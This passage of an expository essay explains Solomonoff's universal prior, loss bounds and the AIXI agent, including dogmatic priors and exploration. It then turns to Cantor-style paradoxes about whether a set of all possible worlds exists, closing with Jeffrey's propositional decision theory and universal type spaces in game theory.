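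A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^−ℓ, which is the chance that ℓ tosses of a fair coin would spell it out. Each extra bit therefore halves a program's weight. No program may be the beginning of another, and this ensures that the weights add up to at most one. The probability that the observations begin with x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p),

with the sum running over all programs p whose output begins with x.

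A toy machine with only four programs shows how this works:

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 01, then nothing more |
| 111 | 1/8 | 111111… |

Three of the programs start by printing 0, so M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. After observing a 0, the agent applies ordinary conditionalization, with programs in place of possible worlds. It discards program 111, and the probability that the next digit is 1 becomes (1/4 + 1/8) / (7/8) = 3/7.

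A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and some represent chance. If the machine keeps reading random digits after the end of a program, the program can turn those digits into output. One short program copies them, which amounts to the hypothesis that the observations come from a fair coin. We can also weight each hypothesis ν directly by 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The weighted average of all the hypotheses is the *mixture*, written ξ. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that ξ and M agree up to a constant factor.

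Rathmanner and Hutter also point out that M favors simplicity even though its construction can start by treating all programs of some great length as equally probable. A program 10 bits shorter can be padded to that length in 1,024 ways, so its output gets 1,024 times the probability of an output that requires a full-length program. They regard this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

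### Programs that stop printing

Program 110 in the table prints two digits and then runs forever without printing another. After observing 01, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a 0 and no probability to a 1. The remaining 1/3 belongs to program 110, which predicts neither. A function that can lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*. It satisfies

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x),

whereas a full probability distribution requires the two sides to be equal.

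On the toy machine we could delete program 110. But no procedure can determine, for every program on a universal machine, whether it will go on printing, for the same reason that none can determine whether it will halt. So we can't list exactly those programs that define full probability distributions. If we keep all the programs, we can still approximate M(x). We run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps, then the first three for three, and whenever some program's output reaches x, we add its weight to a running total. The total never falls and it approaches M(x), although we never know how close it is. Functions that we can approximate from below like this are called *lower semicomputable*. The hypothesis class behind the universal prior is the set of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which includes every computable probability distribution and the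 mixture itself.

In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that semimeasures are worth using. A mixture of only the computable probability distributions would also learn any of them and would never lose probability, but we can't approximate it from below. However, the agent's predictions are ratios such as M(x1)/M(x), and as our estimates of both numbers rise, their ratio can go up or down. So even with semimeasures, we can approximate only the probabilities from below, not the predictions we compute from them.

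Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. It might be the chance that the world ends or the agent dies, and some researchers read a semimeasure as representing a set of probability distributions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call semimeasures mainly a technical trick and say that their results do not depend on the interpretation.

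### What a grain of truth guarantees

A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the true hypothesis. Suppose the toy machine is running program 10, so that the observations are 010101…. The agent gives the first digit probability 7/8, the second 3/7, the third 2/3, and every later digit probability one. The *log loss* of each prediction is minus the logarithm, here in base 2, of the probability given to what happened. The losses are 0.19, 1.22 and 0.58 bits, followed by zeros. They add up to exactly 2 bits because the three probabilities multiply to 1/4, which is the prior weight of program 10.

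The general argument is almost as short. Let μ be the true hypothesis and w its prior weight. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is wμ(x), so for every sequence x

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x).

We say that ξ *dominates* μ. The total log loss of a predictor on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole of x, because the probabilities of the successive digits multiply. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

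−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + log(1/w).

The agent's total loss is therefore at most log(1/w) greater than that of someone who knew the truth from the start, however long the sequence. Since this holds for every sequence, it also holds on average.

Suppose, for example, that a deterministic world has weight 1/1024. Someone who knew the truth would lose nothing, so the agent loses at most 10 bits over all time. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true next digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 10 times. The agent from the first section that gave the insincere forecaster a probability of 1 per cent would lose at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, by not having known about him.

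When the truth involves chance, the agent has to learn probabilities, and we can measure how far they are from the true ones. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses a standard inequality between squared error and log loss. The inequality implies that if the true hypothesis has weight 1/1024, the agent's probability for the next digit will be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 350 rounds on average, even over infinitely many rounds.

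The guarantee is weak when the shortest program for the actual world is long. If that program is a million bits long, the bound allows a million bits of loss, so an agent with a short life could mispredict every observation without violating the bound.

The argument used only the fact that w is positive, so any other positive weights on the same hypotheses would yield a similar bound. Sterkenburg concludes that the universal prior predicts well because of dominance, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor contributes. He adds that many other input distributions can replace fair coin tosses and define exactly the same semimeasures, and then the link between high probability and short programs disappears. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) lists a related result, that some semimeasures have the same optimality properties without being Solomonoff priors. Simplicity does affect how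 losses are distributed across worlds, since the bound is smaller for simple worlds. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the actual world is simple.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in 2000. His agent AIXI chooses an action a in each round and receives a *percept* e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an *environment*, which gives the probability of each percept after each course of action. AIXI's mixture weights programs as before:

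ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^−length(p),

with the sum running over all programs p that print percepts beginning with e₁…eₜ when they receive the actions a₁…aₜ.

AIXI wants high rewards, and prefers them sooner. If a reward loses value by a factor γ for each round of delay, the value of a history h of actions and percepts is

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) [(1 − γ) r + γ V(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. AIXI takes an action for which this maximum is reached. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 0.5 in every round has a value of 0.5. The formula applies the same expected-utility rule as the umbrella example, but it looks ahead to every later decision. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for the universal prior by definition. It is also not computable, so its own class of computable environments contains no copy of it.

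Part of the guarantee for prediction carries over to AIXI. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own way of acting will bring. It may never learn how much reward it could have received by acting differently.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers in each round. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 for certain. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that lever B is a trap, which gives no reward and stops both levers from ever giving one again, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that B gives a reward of 1 in every round. The expected reward per round is 0.5 for pulling A forever and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for pulling B forever, so the agent pulls A. Both hypotheses predict that A will give 0.5, so seeing that reward doesn't change the probabilities, and the agent faces the same choice in the next round. It will therefore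 never pull B, and if B does in fact give 1 in every round, the agent will get only half the reward it could have had.

This agent has a grain of truth in its prior, and it gives probability one to every payment it receives, so its log loss is zero. The loss bound covers only the observations the agent makes, and it never makes the one that would correct it. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply either, since the agent believes it will probably lose everything if it looks.

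The example works only if the trap is permanent. If a bad lever B merely wasted one round, trying it once would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × γ × 0.5, which exceeds 0.5 when γ is greater than about 0.89. A patient agent would therefore try B and go back to A if B gave no reward.

Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior can produce the same behaviour. Take any computable policy π, such as "always pull A", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays nothing forever once it deviates. Then form a new mixture,

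ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small number. It still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture too. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same things, and their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. Deviating leads to zero reward if ν is right and to a reward of at most 1 if ξ is right, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, this is 0.09, and AIXI will follow π for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, because fear of punishment keeps the agent loyal to an arbitrary ideology.

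Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit, and a policy that predicts only every third digit correctly. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy would be right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If AIXI cared only about the next reward, it would succeed at this task, because no threat about the future could deter it. They also name a class of problems in which Bayes-optimal agents do learn to act well. In these problems, the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and it looks further ahead over time.

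### Does any agent do better?

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would at least do as well as possible on average in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that Laurent Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). Orseau showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets this standard in every computable environment, because such an agent stops exploring at some point.

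Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent can meet such a standard. They compare the agent's expected future reward at each moment with the most that any agent could obtain from that moment on. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, and *weakly* so if the average gap does. For any computable way of discounting the future, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The proof resembles the lever example. In one environment, A pays 0.5 and B pays nothing, so an agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop making long runs of B. A second environment is identical except that, from that time on, a long enough run of B unlocks a reward of 1 per round. The agent never makes such a run, so it cannot distinguish the two environments and never finds the larger reward.

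An agent that discounts by a constant factor can meet the weak standard, but not if it is both computable and deterministic. Lattimore and Hutter construct one that starts a burst of random actions in round k with probability 1/k and continues it for about log k rounds. Otherwise it acts optimally for the first environment on its list that fits its observations. The bursts eventually become long enough to reach any hidden reward worth having. They also become rare enough that they hardly affect the average. If the agent's patience grows in proportion to its age, the necessary bursts become so long that no agent can meet even the weak standard.

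*Thompson sampling* also explores enough, without a separate schedule of random actions. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment in its class. In the lever example, each draw has a 10 per cent chance of picking the hypothesis that B pays 1, which leads the agent to pull B. The chance that it has not pulled B after 50 draws is about 0.5 per cent. If B does pay 1, the agent collects 1 in every round from its first pull of B onward.

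If B is the trap, the same agent will fall into it. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because once both levers give no reward, zero is the best possible result. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their two standards share this feature. Under the prior in the example, the gamble is a bad one. An agent that draws a new hypothesis in every round and discounts by γ = 0.9 has an expected value of about 0.29, compared with 0.5 for always pulling A. The result on Thompson sampling therefore shows that an agent has to give up some expected utility, as calculated with its own prior, to be sure of eventually acting well in every environment. It doesn't show that the Bayes-optimal agent made a mistake. The case for exploring is much stronger where the agent can recover from its errors, and Leike and his colleagues prove that the total reward lost to Thompson sampling then grows more slowly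 than time.

*Pareto optimality* doesn't set AIXI apart from other policies, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy π and any rival that acts differently after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does, and nothing to one that doesn't. The rival does worse there, so it can't do at least as well as π in every environment. The insincere forecaster plays the same role for the policy of carrying the umbrella only after a dry forecast.

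### Which machine?

Whether the agent was right to avoid lever B depends on whether 0.9 was a reasonable probability for the trap. The universal prior is meant to set such probabilities by program length, but a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a compiler that translates them, so the complexities of any string on the two machines differ by at most a constant. If each machine has a compiler of at most 10 bits for the other's programs, the loss bound changes by at most 10 bits.

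This is reassuring if we fix two machines and then watch a very long sequence. But Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the sequence first, we can choose two machines that give it probabilities in any ratio we like. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss an extreme case, a machine on which an arbitrarily complicated string has a complexity of 1. They consider such machines unnatural and propose to exclude them by requiring a short compiler on some agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this circularity by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another. He found that no stable set of weights exists.

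Requiring short compilers would not exclude dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 needs only 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The compiler that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it is short if the policy is simple, such as "always pull A". A predictor that switched to the dogmatic machine would risk at most 4 more bits of log loss over all time. The same switch can make AIXI never pull lever B, and Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

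The choice of machine also determines which agents count as intelligent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the test. If it uses a different machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. A suitable choice of machine for the test can also bring the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the highest. Leike and Hutter therefore describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, though they think it may still serve as a gold standard.

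### What approximations do

Nobody can run AIXI, so its practical value depends on how well approximations of it work. An early one was MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness, Ng and colleagues described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). It replaces the class of all programs with models in which the next bit depends only on a limited number of recent bits. Context tree weighting averages over all these models, giving more weight to the smaller ones. The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples mostly promising futures, so it doesn't have to consider every course of action.

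Veness and his colleagues tested the agent on small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker, without giving it the rules. It learned to play most of them optimally or nearly optimally. In a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when it could eat them. During training the agent made some moves at random, so its exploration didn't come from the Bayesian rule alone.

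More recent work tries to approximate Solomonoff's predictions with neural networks. A network that perfectly minimises its average log loss on sequences from many sources makes the same predictions as the mixture over those sources. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) therefore trains networks on the output of randomly chosen programs of limited length and running time. As these limits rise and the networks grow, the predictions should come closer to Solomonoff's.

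Li and Teng examine what remains of the loss bound when training is imperfect. Let η be the network's total extra log loss compared with the mixture, averaged over the training sources. For a source of weight w, they prove that the network's total squared error is at most about

1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is familiar, but the second grows in proportion to 1/w. If η is only 0.01 bits, the bound for a source of weight 1/1024 is about 22, compared with 7 for the exact mixture. For a source of weight 2^−30, it is nearly 12 million, compared with 21. Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources the error can be this large, up to a constant factor. For example, a network might predict 50–50 after some opening that hardly ever occurs in training. This barely affects its average loss, but in a world that begins with that opening, its predictions will stay at 50–50 for a very long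 time. The extra squared error, averaged over all sources according to their weights, is less than η, so a network can do very well on a broad test and still fail badly in a particular rare world.

Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare sources a larger share of the training data, because the bound then depends on that share rather than on how rare the sources originally were. Someone must then decide which sources are important, a decision the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

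*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) claims that ordinary language models already approximate Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good predictions don't establish that a network weights programs by their length, since a network can also predict well by picking up statistical regularities. Sterkenburg objects more generally that, for any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff's method. Calling a system an approximation is therefore not very informative unless we also specify the machine and measure how far the system is from the ideal.

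Li and Teng's η measures that distance for a given machine, but it transfers poorly to another. If the complexities on two machines differ by up to c bits, Li and Teng's bound for a network trained with one machine's prior and evaluated under the other's contains η multiplied by 4^c, which is about a million when c is 10.

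## Is there a collection of all possible worlds?

The universal prior gives a positive weight to every world that a program can generate, whichever machine we choose. *Introspective Bayes* uses the same programs to argue that no collection of worlds can be complete. The collection has to exist in full before the agent assigns any probabilities. Each world is a string that some program prints, so a universal machine could run all the programs in turn and join their outputs into a single string, which the essay calls a "cumulation". The essay concludes that this string can't be one of the worlds, because it contains all of them. But a program also prints this string, so it should have been in the collection and had its own probability.

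### Joining the worlds together

The argument works against any finite list. If an agent lists the strings 0, 1 and 01, joining them gives 0101, which isn't on the list. Adding 0101 doesn't help, because joining the strings again gives another new one. But the universal prior covers infinitely many strings, so it matters which ones we join and how.

Suppose the worlds are all the finite strings. Listed with the shorter ones first, they are 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Joined end to end, they make the sequence 0100011011000…, which never ends and so isn't one of the finite strings. It is also very simple, because a short program can print it by counting through the strings. Solomonoff's hypotheses include infinite sequences, so this one already has a weight. The essay objects that such a string is a "world of all worlds" and doesn't specify a way a single world could be. But if a world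 is whatever a program prints, a sequence can contain copies of other worlds and still be a world.

Joining infinite sequences is harder, because a machine that runs the programs one after another will never finish the first. It could instead alternate between the programs, running each for a few steps at a time and printing every new digit as it appears. A single program can do this, so the result is again computable and already has a weight.

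The remaining option is to give every digit a fixed place. Let s₁, s₂, s₃, … be a list of all the computable infinite sequences. Such a list exists because there are no more programs than whole numbers. We can build a single sequence, J, by taking the first digit of s₁, then the second digit of s₁ and the first of s₂, then the third of s₁, the second of s₂ and the first of s₃, and so on. J contains every digit of every computable sequence in a known position.

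No program can print J, and a *diagonal argument* proves it. Suppose that the list begins like this:

| Sequence | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| s₃ | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| s₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

If a program could print J, another program could find the diagonal digits, 0110…, in J and print the opposite of each, 1001…. Its output would differ from s₁ in the first digit, from s₂ in the second, and so on down the list. But its output would be computable, and the list contains all the computable sequences, so no program can print J.

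J is therefore missing from the collection, but it isn't a world under the definition used here, because no program prints it. The argument shows that some sequences are not computable, but not that a collection of the computable ones is contradictory.

The essay also assumes that each world needs a different real number as its probability, so that the worlds use up the real numbers and leave none for the cumulation. But two worlds can share a probability. Even if they couldn't, the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would give infinitely many worlds different probabilities and leave almost all the real numbers unused. The essay's author admits to being especially doubtful about this step.

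### More sets than members

The essay describes its argument as Cantor's paradox applied to possible worlds. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, proved that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. For an infinite set, "more" means we can't pair the members with the subsets so that every subset has a partner.

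The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose that each member x of a set A has a partner f(x), which is a subset of A. Let D be the set of all members that don't belong to their own partners:

D = {x in A : x is not in f(x)}.

If D were the partner of some member d, then d would belong to D exactly when it didn't. So D has no partner, whichever pairing we started with.

The theorem matters to Bayesians because they usually represent a proposition by the set of worlds in which it is true. "It will rain tomorrow" corresponds to the set of worlds where it rains tomorrow. By Cantor's theorem, there are always more such sets than worlds. This is not a problem in itself. The infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, for example, outnumber the programs, but they still form a set, and the fair-coin hypothesis is a prior over that set. A problem does arise if every proposition requires its own world.

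### A world for every thought

A possible world has to settle, among other things, what other people are thinking. David Kaplan derived a paradox from this in *A Problem in Possible Worlds Semantics* (1995), and Lindström's *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* sets out the steps. Suppose that there is a set of all possible worlds, and that every subset of it corresponds to a proposition. For any proposition, it seems possible that the forecaster will be thinking about it, and nothing else, at noon tomorrow. Worlds in which he has different thoughts are different worlds, so there are at least as many worlds as propositions. But there are as many propositions as sets of worlds, and by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of worlds than worlds, which is a contradiction.

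With three worlds, for instance, there are eight propositions for the forecaster to think about, so we need at least eight worlds. Eight worlds give 256 propositions, so we then need at least 256 worlds. Starting with infinitely many worlds doesn't help, because Cantor's theorem applies to infinite sets too.

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, replied that not every set of worlds is something a person could think, because the worlds in most sets have nothing in common that a mind could pick out. Whittle (2009), in *Epistemically Possible Worlds and Propositions*, defends this reply and notes that Kaplan's reasoning itself constructs a proposition that nobody can assert on its own. An example is the set of worlds in which the forecaster has exactly one thought at noon and that thought is false. If this were his only thought at noon, it would be true exactly when it was false, so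 no world can contain it as his only thought at that time. The theory that propositions are sets of worlds does not require that he could think every one of them.

Lindström finds the reply inadequate. He thinks logic alone shouldn't dictate what people can think about, even if there is some deeper reason why they can't think certain things. He also points out that the paradox returns without any assumption about sets. The same contradiction follows if the sentence "Everything the forecaster is thinking at noon is false" expresses a proposition and the forecaster could have that proposition as his only thought at noon. Lewis must therefore deny that the forecaster could have only this thought, even though a short English sentence expresses it, and that is harder to accept than denying that he could think a jumble.

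But people who reject possible worlds have to accept a similar denial, because a simple deductive system is enough to prove the negation of Kaplan's principle (Uzquiano 2018, *Cantorian Counterexamples and the Limits of Thought*). So the contradiction alone is not a reason to give up possible worlds.

Lindström would keep Kaplan's principle and make the sentence depend on context. In any context, "everything" covers only the propositions available there. He proves that if the forecaster could think each available proposition on its own, the proposition the sentence expresses is not among them, though the forecaster can still think it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats the worlds themselves as relative to context. They need to be specific enough to distinguish the possibilities that matter to an inquiry, and a new question may require finer ones.

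Stalnaker's view suits an agent with a limited task, such as the umbrella decision, where the worlds don't have to specify what the forecaster is thinking. If the forecaster's thoughts become relevant, the agent needs a new set of worlds and a prior over them. But, like Savage's small worlds, this approach gives up the single prior that covers every question the agent could ever ask.

### Complete descriptions

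We could also define a world as a complete description, the set of everything that would be true if that world were actual. The description of the actual world would then be the set of all truths. The philosopher Patrick Grim argued in *There Is No Set of All Truths* (1984) that no such set exists. Suppose there were such a set, T. For every subset of T, there is a truth about whether the truth that snow is white belongs to that subset. Different subsets give different truths, so T has at least as many members as subsets, which contradicts Cantor's theorem.

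If propositions are sets of worlds, Grim's argument fails. A set couldn't have had different members, so a true statement about what belongs to a set is true in every possible world. All such statements therefore express the same proposition, the set of all worlds, and Grim's many truths are a single truth. This result is acceptable for an agent that already knows everything logic and mathematics can decide, but it is more awkward for uncertainty about the physical world. Whittle gives the example of water. On a widely accepted view, water could not have been anything but H₂O, so "water is H₂O" is true in every possible world and expresses the same proposition as "tigers are animals". Yet nobody in the eighteenth century knew that water was H₂O, and a Bayesian chemist of the time would have needed worlds in which it wasn't.

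Whittle therefore considers *epistemically possible worlds*, which are ways the world might be for all we know before we have learned anything. A prior is supposed to cover these worlds. A natural proposal is that there is one for every complete and logically consistent description. Whittle tests this proposal with a logically simple property, such as being green. Logic allows any collection of things to be green, and worlds are things, so for every set of worlds there is a consistent description on which exactly the worlds in that set are green, even if this is implausible as metaphysics. The proposal requires a different world for each of these descriptions, so once again there must be as many worlds as sets of worlds.

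A stricter proposal would also exclude any description that someone could refute by reasoning alone. This would suit Bostrom's agent, but Whittle argues that it still allows too many worlds. For any proposition P, consider the description "P is the only proposition that anyone is questioning, and nobody has established anything by reasoning alone". If this can't be refuted by reasoning alone, some world fits it. If it can, then in some possible situation someone refutes it that way and establishes nothing else by reasoning alone. In either case, there is a possible situation that corresponds only to P, and there are again more propositions than worlds.

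This argument blocks the reply Lewis could give to Kaplan, that certain thoughts are impossible. If reasoning alone can establish that a situation is impossible, then establishing it provides the extra situation. The weakest step is perhaps Whittle's assumption that a person could establish such a result and nothing else by reasoning alone, since a long proof usually establishes other results too.

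Some philosophers add impossible worlds to distinguish propositions that are true in all the same possible worlds. *The Hyperintensional Variant of Kaplan's Paradox* (2024) describes a proof by Takashi Yagisawa that a version of the paradox still arises when impossible worlds are included. The paper recommends replacing worlds with *truthmakers*, the particular parts of reality that make a statement true. For instance, the rain outside makes "it is raining" true but doesn't determine who won an election.

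### Rearranging the contents of worlds

In 1984 the philosophers Peter Forrest and David Armstrong reached a similar result without mentioning thoughts or descriptions. They started from a principle of *recombination*. If there could be a unicorn and there could be a dragon, then there could be a world that contains a duplicate of each, because nothing about either one excludes the other.

*All Worlds in One* (Bricker 2018) reconstructs the argument. If recombination is unrestricted, we can recombine entire worlds, so some world must contain separate duplicates of all the worlds. Daniel Nolan, a critic of the argument, named this world Giganto. Suppose that Giganto consists of k atoms, meaning parts that have no smaller parts. For every selection of at least one atom, there is a world containing only that selection. There are 2^k − 1 selections. If each gives a different world, Giganto must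 contain separate duplicates of all these worlds, and each duplicate has at least one atom. Giganto therefore has at least 2^k − 1 atoms, which is more than k whenever k is greater than one. For example, if Giganto had ten atoms, it would need at least 1,023.

Nolan found a gap in the argument. If all atoms were exactly alike, two different selections could give worlds that are exactly alike, which Lewis would count as one. Bricker shows that an infinite Giganto could then escape the contradiction, at least if every atom were also equally far from every other. Selections with the same number of atoms would give the same world, so there would be only as many worlds as sizes of selection, and Giganto could contain them all. Bricker closes the gap with further principles. For example, if any part of a world could be replaced by something of an entirely new kind, there would be a world arranged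 like Giganto in which no two atoms are alike. Different selections from that world would always give different worlds.

Forrest and Armstrong concluded that there is no set of all possible worlds. Lewis kept the set and restricted recombination, so that things can exist together only "size and shape permitting". Bricker agrees that recombination needs a limit but thinks that the worlds are still too numerous to form a set. A world's history could last one instant, or two, or any finite number. This extends naturally to the *ordinals*, which are numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity. In standard set theory there are too many ordinals to form a set, so if each is the length of some world's history, there are also too many worlds. On Bricker's view, the parts of any single world do form a set, so no world is large enough to be Giganto. He admits that he doesn't know how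 to defend the truth of his limit on the size of reality as a whole.

A collection too large to be a set is a problem for a prior, because the standard axioms of probability begin with a set of possibilities. Bricker thinks we can speak of all the worlds in the plural without gathering them into a set. That makes "all possible worlds" intelligible, but it doesn't provide a probability function over them.

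For prediction, the agent can avoid the problem by grouping worlds according to the observations they would produce, as the universal prior does. The possible sequences of 0s and 1s form a set, however many worlds there are. But Bostrom's utility function applies to worlds, and two worlds that give an agent identical observations may differ in something it cares about, such as whether people will be happy a century after it has ceased to exist. The agent must then divide the groups further. One more distinction is enough for this example, but no fixed set of distinctions covers everything an agent might care about.

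### Probabilities without worlds

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) that an agent doesn't need maximally specific worlds at all. He assigned both probability and desirability directly to propositions. If two propositions A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is an average:

des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In the umbrella example, the utility of having an umbrella in the rain is 8. Jeffrey would allow this figure to be an average over more specific possibilities. Suppose that, if the agent carries the umbrella, windy rain and calm rain each have probability 0.2. If their desirabilities are 7 and 9, the desirability of rain with an umbrella is (0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 9) / 0.4 = 8. We could divide windy rain further by temperature, then by what the agent is wearing, and so on. At every stage, the desirability of a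 possibility is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of its more specific cases, so the agent can compare its actions without reaching a final level of detail.

Jeffrey's propositions form a *Boolean algebra*, a collection that contains the negation of any proposition in it and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. In the algebra of propositions about finitely many tosses of a fair coin that is tossed forever, no proposition is maximally specific, because any that could be true can be made more specific by adding the result of another toss. Conditionalization still works, because P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) uses only the probabilities of propositions.

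We can recover worlds from such an algebra by taking the largest consistent sets of its propositions. Bricker (1983) compares theories that build worlds out of propositions in this way with theories that start from worlds. In the coin example, each recovered world specifies the result of every toss but not the weather, so it is complete only relative to the propositions we started with.

Jeffrey's approach does not require each world to settle everything, but the agent's algebra can still leave out possibilities, such as the forecaster's insincerity. An algebra that included every proposition would face Grim's argument again, at least if propositions are as finely divided as he supposes.

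### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists face a practical version of the problem, because a complete description of a game includes what the players believe about one another. Suppose Ann and Bob are going for a walk and need one umbrella between them. Whether Ann should bring hers depends on the weather and on whether Bob will bring his. Bob's decision depends on how likely he thinks it is to rain and on what he expects Ann to do, which depends on what he thinks she believes.

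Ann's *belief hierarchy* describes all this level by level. At the first level, she has a probability for rain. At the second, she has probabilities for combinations of the weather and Bob's first-level belief. At the third, the combinations also include his second-level belief, and the levels continue without end. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels give the same probabilities wherever they overlap. For example, if Ann gives rain a probability of 0.7 at the first level, the probabilities of all the rainy combinations at the second level must add up to 0.7.

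The economist John Harsanyi found a way to describe infinitely many levels at once in the late 1960s. He assigned each player a set of *types*, and gave each type a probability distribution over the state of nature and the other player's type. Here is an example with two types each:

| Type | Rain, other player is type 1 | Rain, other player is type 2 | Dry, other player is type 1 | Dry, other player is type 2 |
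|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ann 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Bob 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bob 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If Ann is type 1, her probability for rain is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Bob's is 0.8 if he is type 1 and 0.3 if he is type 2. Ann gives a probability of 0.7 that Bob is type 1, so at the second level she is 70 per cent sure that he thinks rain has a probability of 0.8. If Bob is type 1, he gives a probability of 0.6 that Ann is type 1. Ann is therefore 70 per cent sure that he is 60 per cent sure that she gives rain a probability of 0.7. We can continue to any level using only these four rows.

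The table leaves out most possible beliefs. Neither type of Bob gives rain a probability of 0.5, for instance, so Ann can't consider that he might. We could add more types, but each new type of one person gives the other something new to have beliefs about, so it might seem that we could never finish.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985) that we can. Let S be the set of states of nature, here rain and no rain. If S satisfies certain mathematical conditions, there is a *universal type space* T that contains every coherent hierarchy. It satisfies

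T ≅ Δ(S × T),

where Δ(S × T) is the set of all probability distributions over the state of nature and the other player's type, and ≅ means that the two sides correspond one to one. Every type is such a distribution, and every such distribution is a type.

Cantor's theorem doesn't forbid this pairing, because the theorem concerns sets of types, and T has to match only the probability distributions. A distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, for example, is fixed by the probabilities it gives to intervals that start and end at fractions. There are therefore only as many distributions as there are numbers between 0 and 1, whereas there are more sets of such numbers. Mertens and Zamir's players assign probabilities only to a restricted family of sets, so their theorem relies on a restriction much like the one Lewis proposed. The restriction is easier to defend here because mathematicians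 already had reasons to impose it on probability.

Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet removed most of the conditions on S in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1998) and proved that a universal type space still exists, although some coherent hierarchies may then not correspond to any type. In *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (1998), they showed that there is no universal space for models of knowledge, which specify the states each player considers possible without assigning them probabilities.

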